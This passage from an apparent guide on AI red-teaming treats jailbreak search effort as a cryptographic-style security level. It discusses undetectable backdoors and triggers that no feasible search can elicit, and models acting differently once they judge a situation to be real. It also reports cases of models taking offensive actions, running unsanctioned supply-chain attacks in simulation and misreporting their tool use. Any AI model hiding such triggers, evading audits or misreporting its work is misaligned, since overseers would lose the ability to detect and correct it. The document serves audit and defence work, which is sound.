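The training thus added about 2.2 bits, or a factor of 4.4 in the attacker's computation. The model reached 45.6 bits after supervised fine-tuning alone, then fell by about one bit to 44.5 in its final version.

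The 45.2 bits here and a cipher's 128 bits are in different units, which is one reason not to conclude that the model is 83 bits weaker. A step in key search is a trial of one key, while a step here is one multiplication or addition. A computer that tried a billion keys a second would need about 11 hours to try 2^45.2 keys, while a single GPU can perform that many floating-point operations in under a second.

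The larger problem is the short list of attacks, which a better choice of unit would not fix. The minimum for AES covers every attack that cryptanalysts have published since 1998, while the minimum for Tulu3 covers only three, none of which adapts to the model's defences. The measured effort for the easiest attack is uncertain by about 5%, or less than 0.1 bits, but the choice among the three attacks changes the result by 3.7 bits. A fourth attack could easily lower the minimum by more than the 2.2 bits that training added.

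For key search, T/ε is the same at every budget, so one number gives the security level for any success probability. But a jailbreak's level depends on the success rate the attacker wants, and the template-based attack never reached 70% on the DPO version.

Adding bits of security by enlarging the model also takes a lot of computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The template-based attack took 2.8 times as much effort against the larger version, a gain of about 1.5 bits. But the larger version has about 15 times as many parameters, so each ordinary reply takes roughly 15 times as much computation. Enlarging the model therefore increases the developer's work more than the attacker's, whereas a cipher's user can make the attacker's work enormously harder with a little extra computation.

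Expressing the size of an empty search in bits can make it sound much stronger than it is. In the invented audit, the two beginners of search A used 5,600 TFLOPs, so they could report that they had found no trigger in 2^52 operations. The specialists of search B could report almost 2^64. Both figures are correct and exceed the 45.2 bits of the jailbreak, but they measure only the computation the searchers used. A security level estimates the computation needed to succeed, and the team has no such estimate because neither search succeeded.

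### When the estimates fail

In July 2022, NIST kept SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys, in its competition for quantum-resistant standards. SIKE's designers had rated its smallest version at least as hard to break as AES-128. Within weeks of NIST's decision, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke that version in about an hour on a single processor core, or about 2^43 cycles at three billion cycles a second.

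SIKE had most of the advantages listed above. Its design was public, a break was well defined, and specialists had studied the underlying idea for 11 years, since 2011, without finding a fatal attack. Its security level then collapsed suddenly instead of declining gradually as computers got faster. The cause was an attack by two people who applied mathematics from the 1990s that others had overlooked. If this can happen to a system with a precise definition of a break and a decade of expert study, a developer should expect it more often with language models.

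A more recent case shows that finding a new weakness can leave a security level unchanged. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, for some of the mathematical problems behind two NIST standards. The algorithm beats earlier methods only at sizes far larger than those in use. At the sizes in use, an independent review group of 21 researchers estimated that it would need at least a 302-digit number of operations, or about 2^1000, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The security level depends only on the known attack that needs the fewest operations, so this algorithm doesn't change it.

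The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the result still lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the family of problems behind both standards. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* gives the reviewers' explanation that, if designers enlarged the standards in a certain way, security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than people had believed. The reviewers also expect others to improve the attack. A report on a search of a language model could include similar results, such as a method that finds triggers too slowly to matter today but improves with every new version.

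Users of cryptography plan for the possibility that a security estimate is wrong. The reviewers advise them to choose the highest security level that each application can support and to combine methods that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break all of them. Government agencies and vendors also stress "crypto-agility", the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system around it. A developer of language models could likewise guard against a wrong estimate by combining safeguards that are unlikely to fail together and preparing to withdraw a model quickly.

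### Free preparation

In 2013, Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange pointed out a further problem, in the definitions. Bellare and colleagues count an attacker's running time plus the size of the attacker's program, but not the work of creating the program, so the attacker can start with a huge table of precomputed results. For a 128-bit key, a method known since 1980 needs a table with about 2^85 entries, and then about 2^85 steps to find any key. Read literally, the definition gives AES-128 a level of about 86 instead of 128.

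AES is no weaker in practice, because preparing the table takes about 2^128 steps, as many as trying every key. Bernstein and Lange discussed several repairs, including counting the hardware an attack occupies as well as its time, and excluding attacks that exist mathematically but that nobody knows how to produce.

If a security level leaves out the work of preparing an attack, the level for any hidden trigger would be close to zero, because the attacker's program could already contain the trigger. A developer who publishes a level in bits should therefore count that work and state how many targets the same preparation covers.

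### Triggers that no feasible search can find

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has described a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of a large number that nobody can yet factor. The number could be RSA-2048, from a public factoring challenge. The model can check proposed factors with one multiplication, but a tester who wants to trigger the behaviour has to find them first. NIST puts the work of breaking an RSA key of this size at 112 bits, or about 2^112 operations, so extending red teaming from 40 hours to 40 million would make no difference. The factors might then appear in the news once somebody builds a large enough quantum computer.

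This makes the behaviour infeasible to elicit, but an auditor might still detect it. An auditor who found the test in the weights could replace the number with one whose factors they know and watch what the model does. Whether a trigger can also escape this kind of inspection is a separate question.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that whoever trains a model can sometimes plant a backdoor that is undetectable. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that decides on loans. The model performs well in every test, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by changing it slightly. The table summarises their two kinds of construction.

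| | Based on digital signatures | Based on tampered randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Classifiers from two simple training methods |
| What the auditor has | Unlimited questions to the original and altered models, within feasible computing time | All the weights and the training data |
| What the auditor can't do | Find even one input on which the two models differ | Tell the altered model from a clean one |
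| Assumption | Nobody can forge the signatures | Certain lattice problems, or a problem about hidden patterns in networks, are hard |

Under the first construction, an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs has practically no chance of detecting a trigger, so a search that finds nothing leaves the probability of a trigger unchanged. The trigger also survives some further training. The second construction is more worrying because the company follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

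Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to assume the risk of a hidden trigger. Their theorems only partly support this conclusion for large language models. The result against auditors with full access covers two simple training methods, neither of which resembles how chatbots are trained. The proofs also describe what happens as models and keys grow, so they don't give a security level in bits for any particular model. They rest on the same kind of assumption that failed for SIKE.

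Some later work uses transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) reviews a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. Draguns and colleagues claim that even an auditor with those weights can't elicit the hidden behaviour. Kaneko also cites a 2025 proof by Christiano and colleagues that if a strong form of program scrambling is possible and attackers can choose any function, no efficient defender can reliably recognise the trigger when it arrives.

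### What this means for dispositions that nobody planted

All these constructions need someone who holds a secret and can tamper with the weights or the randomness, and an accidental disposition has no such person behind it. Kaneko's result suggests that this difference matters a great deal. He studies triggers that enter a model only through the labels of training examples, which mark the inputs that should set off the behaviour. If training on these examples installs the rule, the training procedure has learned it from them, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. A rule that is too hard to learn can't enter the model this way.

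Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using one easy rule and one hard rule, both with a secret key. With 10,000 examples of the trigger, the models followed the easy rule on new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. On the hard rule, the models and the defender both stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The models had memorised many of their training examples but hadn't learned the rule. Ordinary training therefore seems a poor way to produce cryptographic secrets deliberately, and it should be even less likely to produce them by accident.

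The result is less reassuring for an auditor whose search has found nothing, because Kaneko's defender starts with examples of the trigger and this auditor has none. He states that his proof covers reconstructing a rule from examples, not detecting that a trigger exists or finding a first example. In another experiment, the defender used an existing search tool to get examples from the model itself. This worked for triggers that combine up to eight strings of text, but most runs failed at ten. The tool was also given the exact response that the trigger produces, which an auditor usually doesn't have.

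A rule can be easy to learn but hard to satisfy. Checking a factorisation takes only multiplication, which language models learn without anyone planting a backdoor, but finding the factors may be infeasible. So a model would not need a secret key to have a trigger that testers can't produce. It would need a disposition to act differently once it is sure that a situation is real, and the ability to recognise evidence that testers can't fake. A factorisation is the extreme case of such evidence, but a payment that has really cleared or a verifiable record of future events might also serve.

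Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such a disposition. But failed attempts to elicit it are almost no evidence against it, since they would fail whether or not it existed. For current models, the experiments support the more optimistic view. The accidental triggers studied so far, such as the sea in the model trained on poisonous fish recipes, were broad and close to the training data. Auditors are therefore more likely to miss such triggers by looking in the wrong place than because of a mathematical barrier. That could change as models get better at telling tests from real use.

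In the invented audit, the risk of a cryptographic trigger depends largely on who ran the training stage that separates the clean version from the suspect one. If an outside contractor ran it and could edit the weights, the 60% detection probability estimated from ordinary planted triggers doesn't apply to a cryptographic one, and another 400 hours of prompts would not help. The developer would do better to repeat the stage on its own machines, with its own data and random numbers. If the developer ran the original stage itself, only an insider could have planted such a trigger, and the specialists' search is still relevant to most of what could have gone wrong by accident.

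## From search effort to residual risk

If a jailbreak takes six weeks to find, the harm a developer should expect still depends on how many people will look for one, how long they will persist and what they could do with it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) combines these quantities in one calculation. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The one in the paper concerns a hypothetical developer who wants to show that a chatbot adds little to the danger from novices, meaning people with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend.

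### From red-team hours to expected harm

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Each red teamer tries to get the protected model to fulfil them, in any order. The developer grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards), then plots each red teamer's fulfilled requests against time spent.

Account bans would disrupt this test, because red teamers would spend much of their time opening new accounts. The developer therefore switches bans off, tells red teamers when they would have lost an account, and adds a time penalty for each one. A separate team measures the penalty by trying to get round the identity checks. In an invented example, if a red teamer works for 30 hours and would have lost three accounts that each take five hours to replace, the work counts as 45 hours on the curve.

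The expected harm per year is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long people persist, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. Experts estimate a, D and f. They also estimate p(t) for people without the chatbot and, with the help of capability tests, for people with an unprotected one. The safeguards then stretch the second curve:

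p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Someone who makes r requests at a rate of Q per week needs r/Q weeks with the unprotected model. The safeguards add E(r) weeks, which the developer takes from the red team's curves, but don't change the person's chance of success. The chatbot's contribution to the risk is R with the protected model minus R with no model.

In an invented example, 20 people a year attempt a harmful project. Each week of work raises each person's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points without the model and by 1 percentage point with an unprotected model. The red team needed six weeks, including the time penalty for bans, to find a universal jailbreak, and the safeguards caused no delay after that.

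| Share of people | Give up after | Success without the model | With the unprotected model | With the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 weeks | 0.4% | 4% | 0% |
| 30% | 10 weeks | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 26 weeks | 2.6% | 26% | 20% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.16 | 1.6 | 0.64 |

The safeguards reduce the model's contribution from 1.44 successes a year to 0.48. The most persistent tenth of the people account for 0.4 of the remaining 0.64, so the result depends heavily on a group that experts probably know little about. If that group were twice as large, and the least persistent group smaller by the same number of people, the model's contribution would be 0.84. The zero in the table is slightly too optimistic because it assumes that people in the first group spend all four weeks on the safeguards. They would do better if they ignored the model, and doing so would add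 about 0.05 successes a year.

If the red team had searched for six weeks without finding a jailbreak, the result would be censored, meaning that the true delay would be longer than six weeks. The developer could then treat 0.48 as an upper estimate, but only if the red team was at least as good at finding jailbreaks as the people it represents.

### Are the red teamers good enough?

Clymer and colleagues explicitly require red teamers to be more competent on average than the novices, to have comparable resources and to want to succeed. The developer hires people with a record of breaking safeguards, pays bonuses for success and drops those who do much worse than the others. Red teamers may not own shares in the company. They may use anything a novice could use, including jailbreaks sold on black markets.

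Those measures make it plausible that a red teamer would beat a novice who works alone. But a novice can copy someone else's jailbreak, so the novice's own ability may hardly matter. In the example, the model's contribution rises from 0.48 to 1.04 successes a year if people need only two weeks to get past the safeguards, and to 1.44 if they can use a published jailbreak at once. Comparing averages also hides the fastest searchers. If discovery times have a mean of six weeks and a constant hazard, one searcher in ten succeeds within about four and a half days and can pass the result on.

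Clymer and colleagues answer this with commitments about what happens after release. The red team keeps searching, with months available for long projects, and watches for jailbreaks that others publish or sell. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the developer's threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. When they simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a response within one month is fast enough. They acknowledge that this would be too slow for harm that takes only days to cause. A group that keeps its jailbreak secret would also escape notice, and the one-month period might never begin.

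They describe the whole calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It is still better than the total search effort alone, because a reader who disagrees with the value for persistence or skill can change it and see the effect.

We can use the invented audit to make a similar estimate for a thief who obtains the weights and searches for a trigger. Suppose the thief repeats search B with the same skill and budget. The thief then has a 0.5% to 2.6% chance of finding a trigger that the specialists missed, depending on which of the three earlier discovery curves applies. If the chance of theft is 5% a year (another invented figure), the risk from this route is roughly 0.02% to 0.13% a year. This estimate excludes the risk from whoever planted the trigger.

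### Triggers that nobody is searching for

Clymer and colleagues explicitly set hidden misbehaviour aside. They argue that it isn't a plausible threat in their case, because the chatbot can't cause large-scale harm by itself and its rare misbehaviour is unlikely to coincide with somebody's attempt at misuse. That is reasonable for a safety case about novices. For a trigger that ordinary users or events can set off, however, a developer needs a different calculation, in which the volume of traffic replaces the effort of attackers:

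expected failures = failure rate × number of uses.

Suppose a developer tests a model on a million inputs drawn at random from real traffic and sees no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as three in a million. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 3,000 failures, even if the traffic never changes and the judge never misses a failure. The developer would need three billion tests without a failure to lower the limit to one expected failure in a billion uses, and at that limit there would still be a 63% chance of at least one failure. Whether 3,000 failures are tolerable depends on the behaviour, since deleting a company's records does far more harm than switching to French.

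Developers can sometimes estimate rare failure rates with fewer tests by making failures more common and then correcting for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses altered, less safe versions of a model to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would have only about a 5% chance of including even one failure. But the method starts from a given input, so it can measure how often the model fails on a question about fishing only if the auditor has already thought to ask about fishing.

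### Forecasting what a larger deployment will reveal

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. For each query, they measure the probability p that the model's reply shows the behaviour, using the model's token probabilities or many sampled replies. If the model refuses a query 9,999 times in 10,000, they record a risk of 0.0001, whereas an ordinary test that checks one reply would usually record a pass.

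They want to know the value of p for the worst query among n. They convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and use a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls roughly in a straight line at the top end. If ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then

ln(1/n) = a·ψ(n) + b,

with a negative value of a. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n.

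Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a p of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000 (invented figures). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the line implies that each further tenfold increase in queries shrinks it by a third of its current value. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have a p of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60. A developer who had sampled one reply to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

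For the main test, another model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Errors of this size are less alarming than they sound because most of the probabilities were tiny. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any reply containing a key term as a success. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

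The method has limits that matter for hidden triggers. The forecast comes from a line fitted to only ten scores, so a different sample of queries can change it considerably. In the experiments, deployments had at most 1,000 times as many queries as the tests, and both sets of queries always came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study users who adapt their queries or begin to use the model in new ways.

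The line also has to continue smoothly. A trigger like Gaperon's three Latin words makes the probability jump suddenly, so the ten highest scores from a test without those words would show no sign of it. The method might do better with the model trained on poisonous fish recipes, if questions about food or travel raise the probability slightly even when they don't mention the sea. In either case, the developer has to know which behaviour to measure.

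*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) continues this work on ten open and two leading commercial models. Its method provokes extreme use of computing resources, then estimates how often a model's use would exceed a given level on a reference set of prompts. This avoids waiting for the behaviour to appear by chance, but the estimate's usefulness still depends on how well the reference prompts match later use.

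### When a directed search can stand in for traffic

Jones and colleagues point out that an optimised search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, or miss common ones because it covers the wrong kind of input. A directed search can bound the failure rate in traffic only if it gives enough weight to every input that causes a failure.

Let P(x) again be the probability of input x in traffic, G(x) its probability in the search, and F(x) = 1 if the model fails on x. If G(x) is at least P(x)/k for every failing input, then

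Σ P(x)F(x) ≤ k · Σ G(x)F(x).

When n inputs drawn independently from G produce no failure, the rule of three bounds the second sum by 3/n, so the failure rate in traffic is below 3k/n with 95% confidence.

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns a fishing trip, the invented figure used earlier. If a search gives one prompt in ten to fishing trips, and those prompts otherwise vary as users' do, its k for this topic is 0.01. Its 10,000 prompts are as informative about fishing trips as a million random conversations. If the search leaves the topic out, k is infinite and there is no bound. Nobody knows k for search B, because the program chose its prompts without reference to what users type.

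The model must also behave during the search as it would in real use. Williams and colleagues had copies of GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were tests. The copies labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations in every traditional evaluation in the study as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily change its behaviour, but a disposition that appears only when the model classifies a situation as real could stay hidden in all the traditional evaluations and be much more likely to appear in the simulated conversations.

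A model's belief about its situation can also be wrong. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic edited the record to make this clearer, the model still took offensive actions. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model will behave better once it has good evidence that the situation is real.

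Agents with tools are harder to test realistically because a simulation has to imitate files, programs and network services. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools' responses and had a second model guess which of two runs was real. The second model initially chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, when the simulating model had the original conversation, the matching code, past tool responses and other aids. Outside auditors rarely have such records. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent ChatGPT traffic with a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The public collection is good enough for a rough estimate of common failures, but it can't show what happens with tools or topics it doesn't include.

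### Setting an expiry date

Even a well-supported claim can become outdated within months. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A rating can also have a partly wrong basis for months without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the same risk report, describes a gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company overlooked for eleven months. Its discovery led to a worse retrospective rating for chemical and biological risks.

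The next table lists changes that should void a claim immediately, whatever its expiry date.

| Change | Why the old result no longer applies | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or further training | The team searched a different model | Repeat the search and the test on planted triggers |
| New tools or kinds of user | The model meets situations that the search left out | Test these situations and sample the new traffic |
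| Better attack method | The old method no longer represents attackers | Search again with the new method |
| Cheaper computation | The same money buys a larger search | Recalculate what an attacker can afford |
| More capable AI searchers | Beginners can do what once took specialists | Search again with the newest agents |

A newer model isn't necessarily safer. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Rates can also change under the same model name. For the typical category of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found that rates varied more within one model's lifetime than between successive models. They caution that OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings during those periods, but such changes would also invalidate a claim about residual risk.

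Better and cheaper searching happens gradually, so a developer can use it to set a date. Let m be the effort of the completed search divided by the effort expected from an attacker today, and let d be the time in which the amount of searching that a fixed sum buys doubles. The attacker's search catches up with the completed one after

t = d · log₂ m.

If the team searched for 40 hours, expects attackers to spend the equivalent of 20, and assumes a doubling time of six months (an invented figure), then m is 2 and the claim should lapse after six months. If attackers can already match the 40 hours, m is 1 and the claim has no margin from the start. A new method can invalidate the claim sooner, so the developer should look again by that date at the latest.

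The period should start when the team stops collecting evidence. Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk (2025) has an evidence cutoff of 20 August and a final version dated 26 October, so a six-month claim that started on the second date would run 67 days too long. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic now publishes its risk reports every three to six months, which would fit this kind of expiry date.

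Between reviews, a standing bounty on the current system can bring in reports of faults that the team missed. The developer also has to say who will act on a report and how quickly. None of this helps much once the weights are public. No search can support a claim about published weights, because the claim would have to hold for as long as people use them.

### Two published statements

Before GPT-5.4's production results came in, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that ChatGPT traffic would contain no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 0.003% or more. Their audit of real conversations then found none. This is one of the better-specified statements of 2026. The table checks their paper's main text against the nine fields.

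| Field | Given? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Yes | GPT-5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT |
| Behaviour sought | Partly | Any new misalignment, without a boundary for what counts |
| Searcher | Partly | An automated auditing pipeline, with little about its design |
| Access | Yes | Conversations, plus the model's reasoning for some judgements |
| Method | Yes | Random sample of eligible conversations |
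| Budget | Partly | About 1.3 million conversations from four releases together |
| Judge of success | Partly | GPT-5 graders for known categories, less detail for new ones |
| Stopping rule | Partly | A threshold chosen in advance |
| Outcome | Yes | No new kind of misbehaviour found |

The sample excludes business accounts, programming interfaces and conversations with attached files, so the statement doesn't cover them. The paper doesn't specify how long the statement holds, but it warns that forecasts depend on the traffic in the sample.

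The biggest gap is in the evidence for the detection probability. All of it comes from one behaviour, "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. This first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that their audit would have caught it before release. They call this limited evidence from a relatively common behaviour. Calculator hacking occurred about 35 times per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.4's traffic, more than ten times the 0.003% threshold, so its detection doesn't show that the audit would find a behaviour at the threshold. A behaviour just below the threshold could still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion replies.

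The other statement is a heading in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6: "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". Context-dependent misalignment is close to a disposition with a trigger. The heading gives a behaviour and an outcome, and the report's title gives the model. The heading omits the searcher, access, method, budget, judge and stopping rule, and "limited" could mean almost any rate. A reader should look for those details in the body of the report before relying on the heading.

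METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed unredacted versions of this report from 11 February and 3 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judges that the evidence is generally clearly represented but that some places need more analysis. Such a review can show whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, but it doesn't replace a second search of the model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the company's August report but didn't, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

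METR has also done its own assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the assessment window as 16 February to 16 March 2026, so readers know which period the evidence describes.

### The finished claim

The team in the invented audit originally reported:

> 40 hours, nothing found.

For search B, it could now write the following. The dates and version number are invented too.

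> From 1 to 4 December 2026, four outside specialists searched version 3.2 of the model, without filters, for a trigger that makes it switch language. They played the role of an outsider who had stolen the weights, so they had the weights and an earlier clean version but not the training data. They had experience of jailbreaks but not of hidden triggers, and received a fixed fee plus a bonus for a confirmed find. Each worked for ten hours, a limit the team set in advance, and did not examine internal signals. Their program sent 2 million prompts, adapting them to earlier results, and the search cost $8,100. All runs finished, and a language detector that the team had checked on known cases found no switch. The same specialists later used the same method and budget to search for ten planted triggers and found six (95% interval: 31% to 83%). These were all four triggers based on meaning, one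 of three based on fixed phrases and one of three based on combinations of conditions. They raised no false alarms on five clean models. For a reader who started with a 10% probability of such a trigger, the result lowers it to 4.3% (1.9% to 7.1%), provided that a real trigger is as easy to find as the planted ones. The result does not cover other behaviours, cryptographic triggers or how often users will encounter a trigger. It lapses on 1 June 2027, or as soon as the developer changes the model, gives it new tools or learns of a better search method. The team will then repeat both the search and the test on planted triggers with the best AI agents available.

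A press release has no room for the full claim, but it could say, "Four specialists with access to the model's weights spent 40 hours searching for a language-switching trigger and found none, using a method that found six of ten planted triggers." This sentence leaves out the expiry date and most of the limits, so the press release should link to the full claim.
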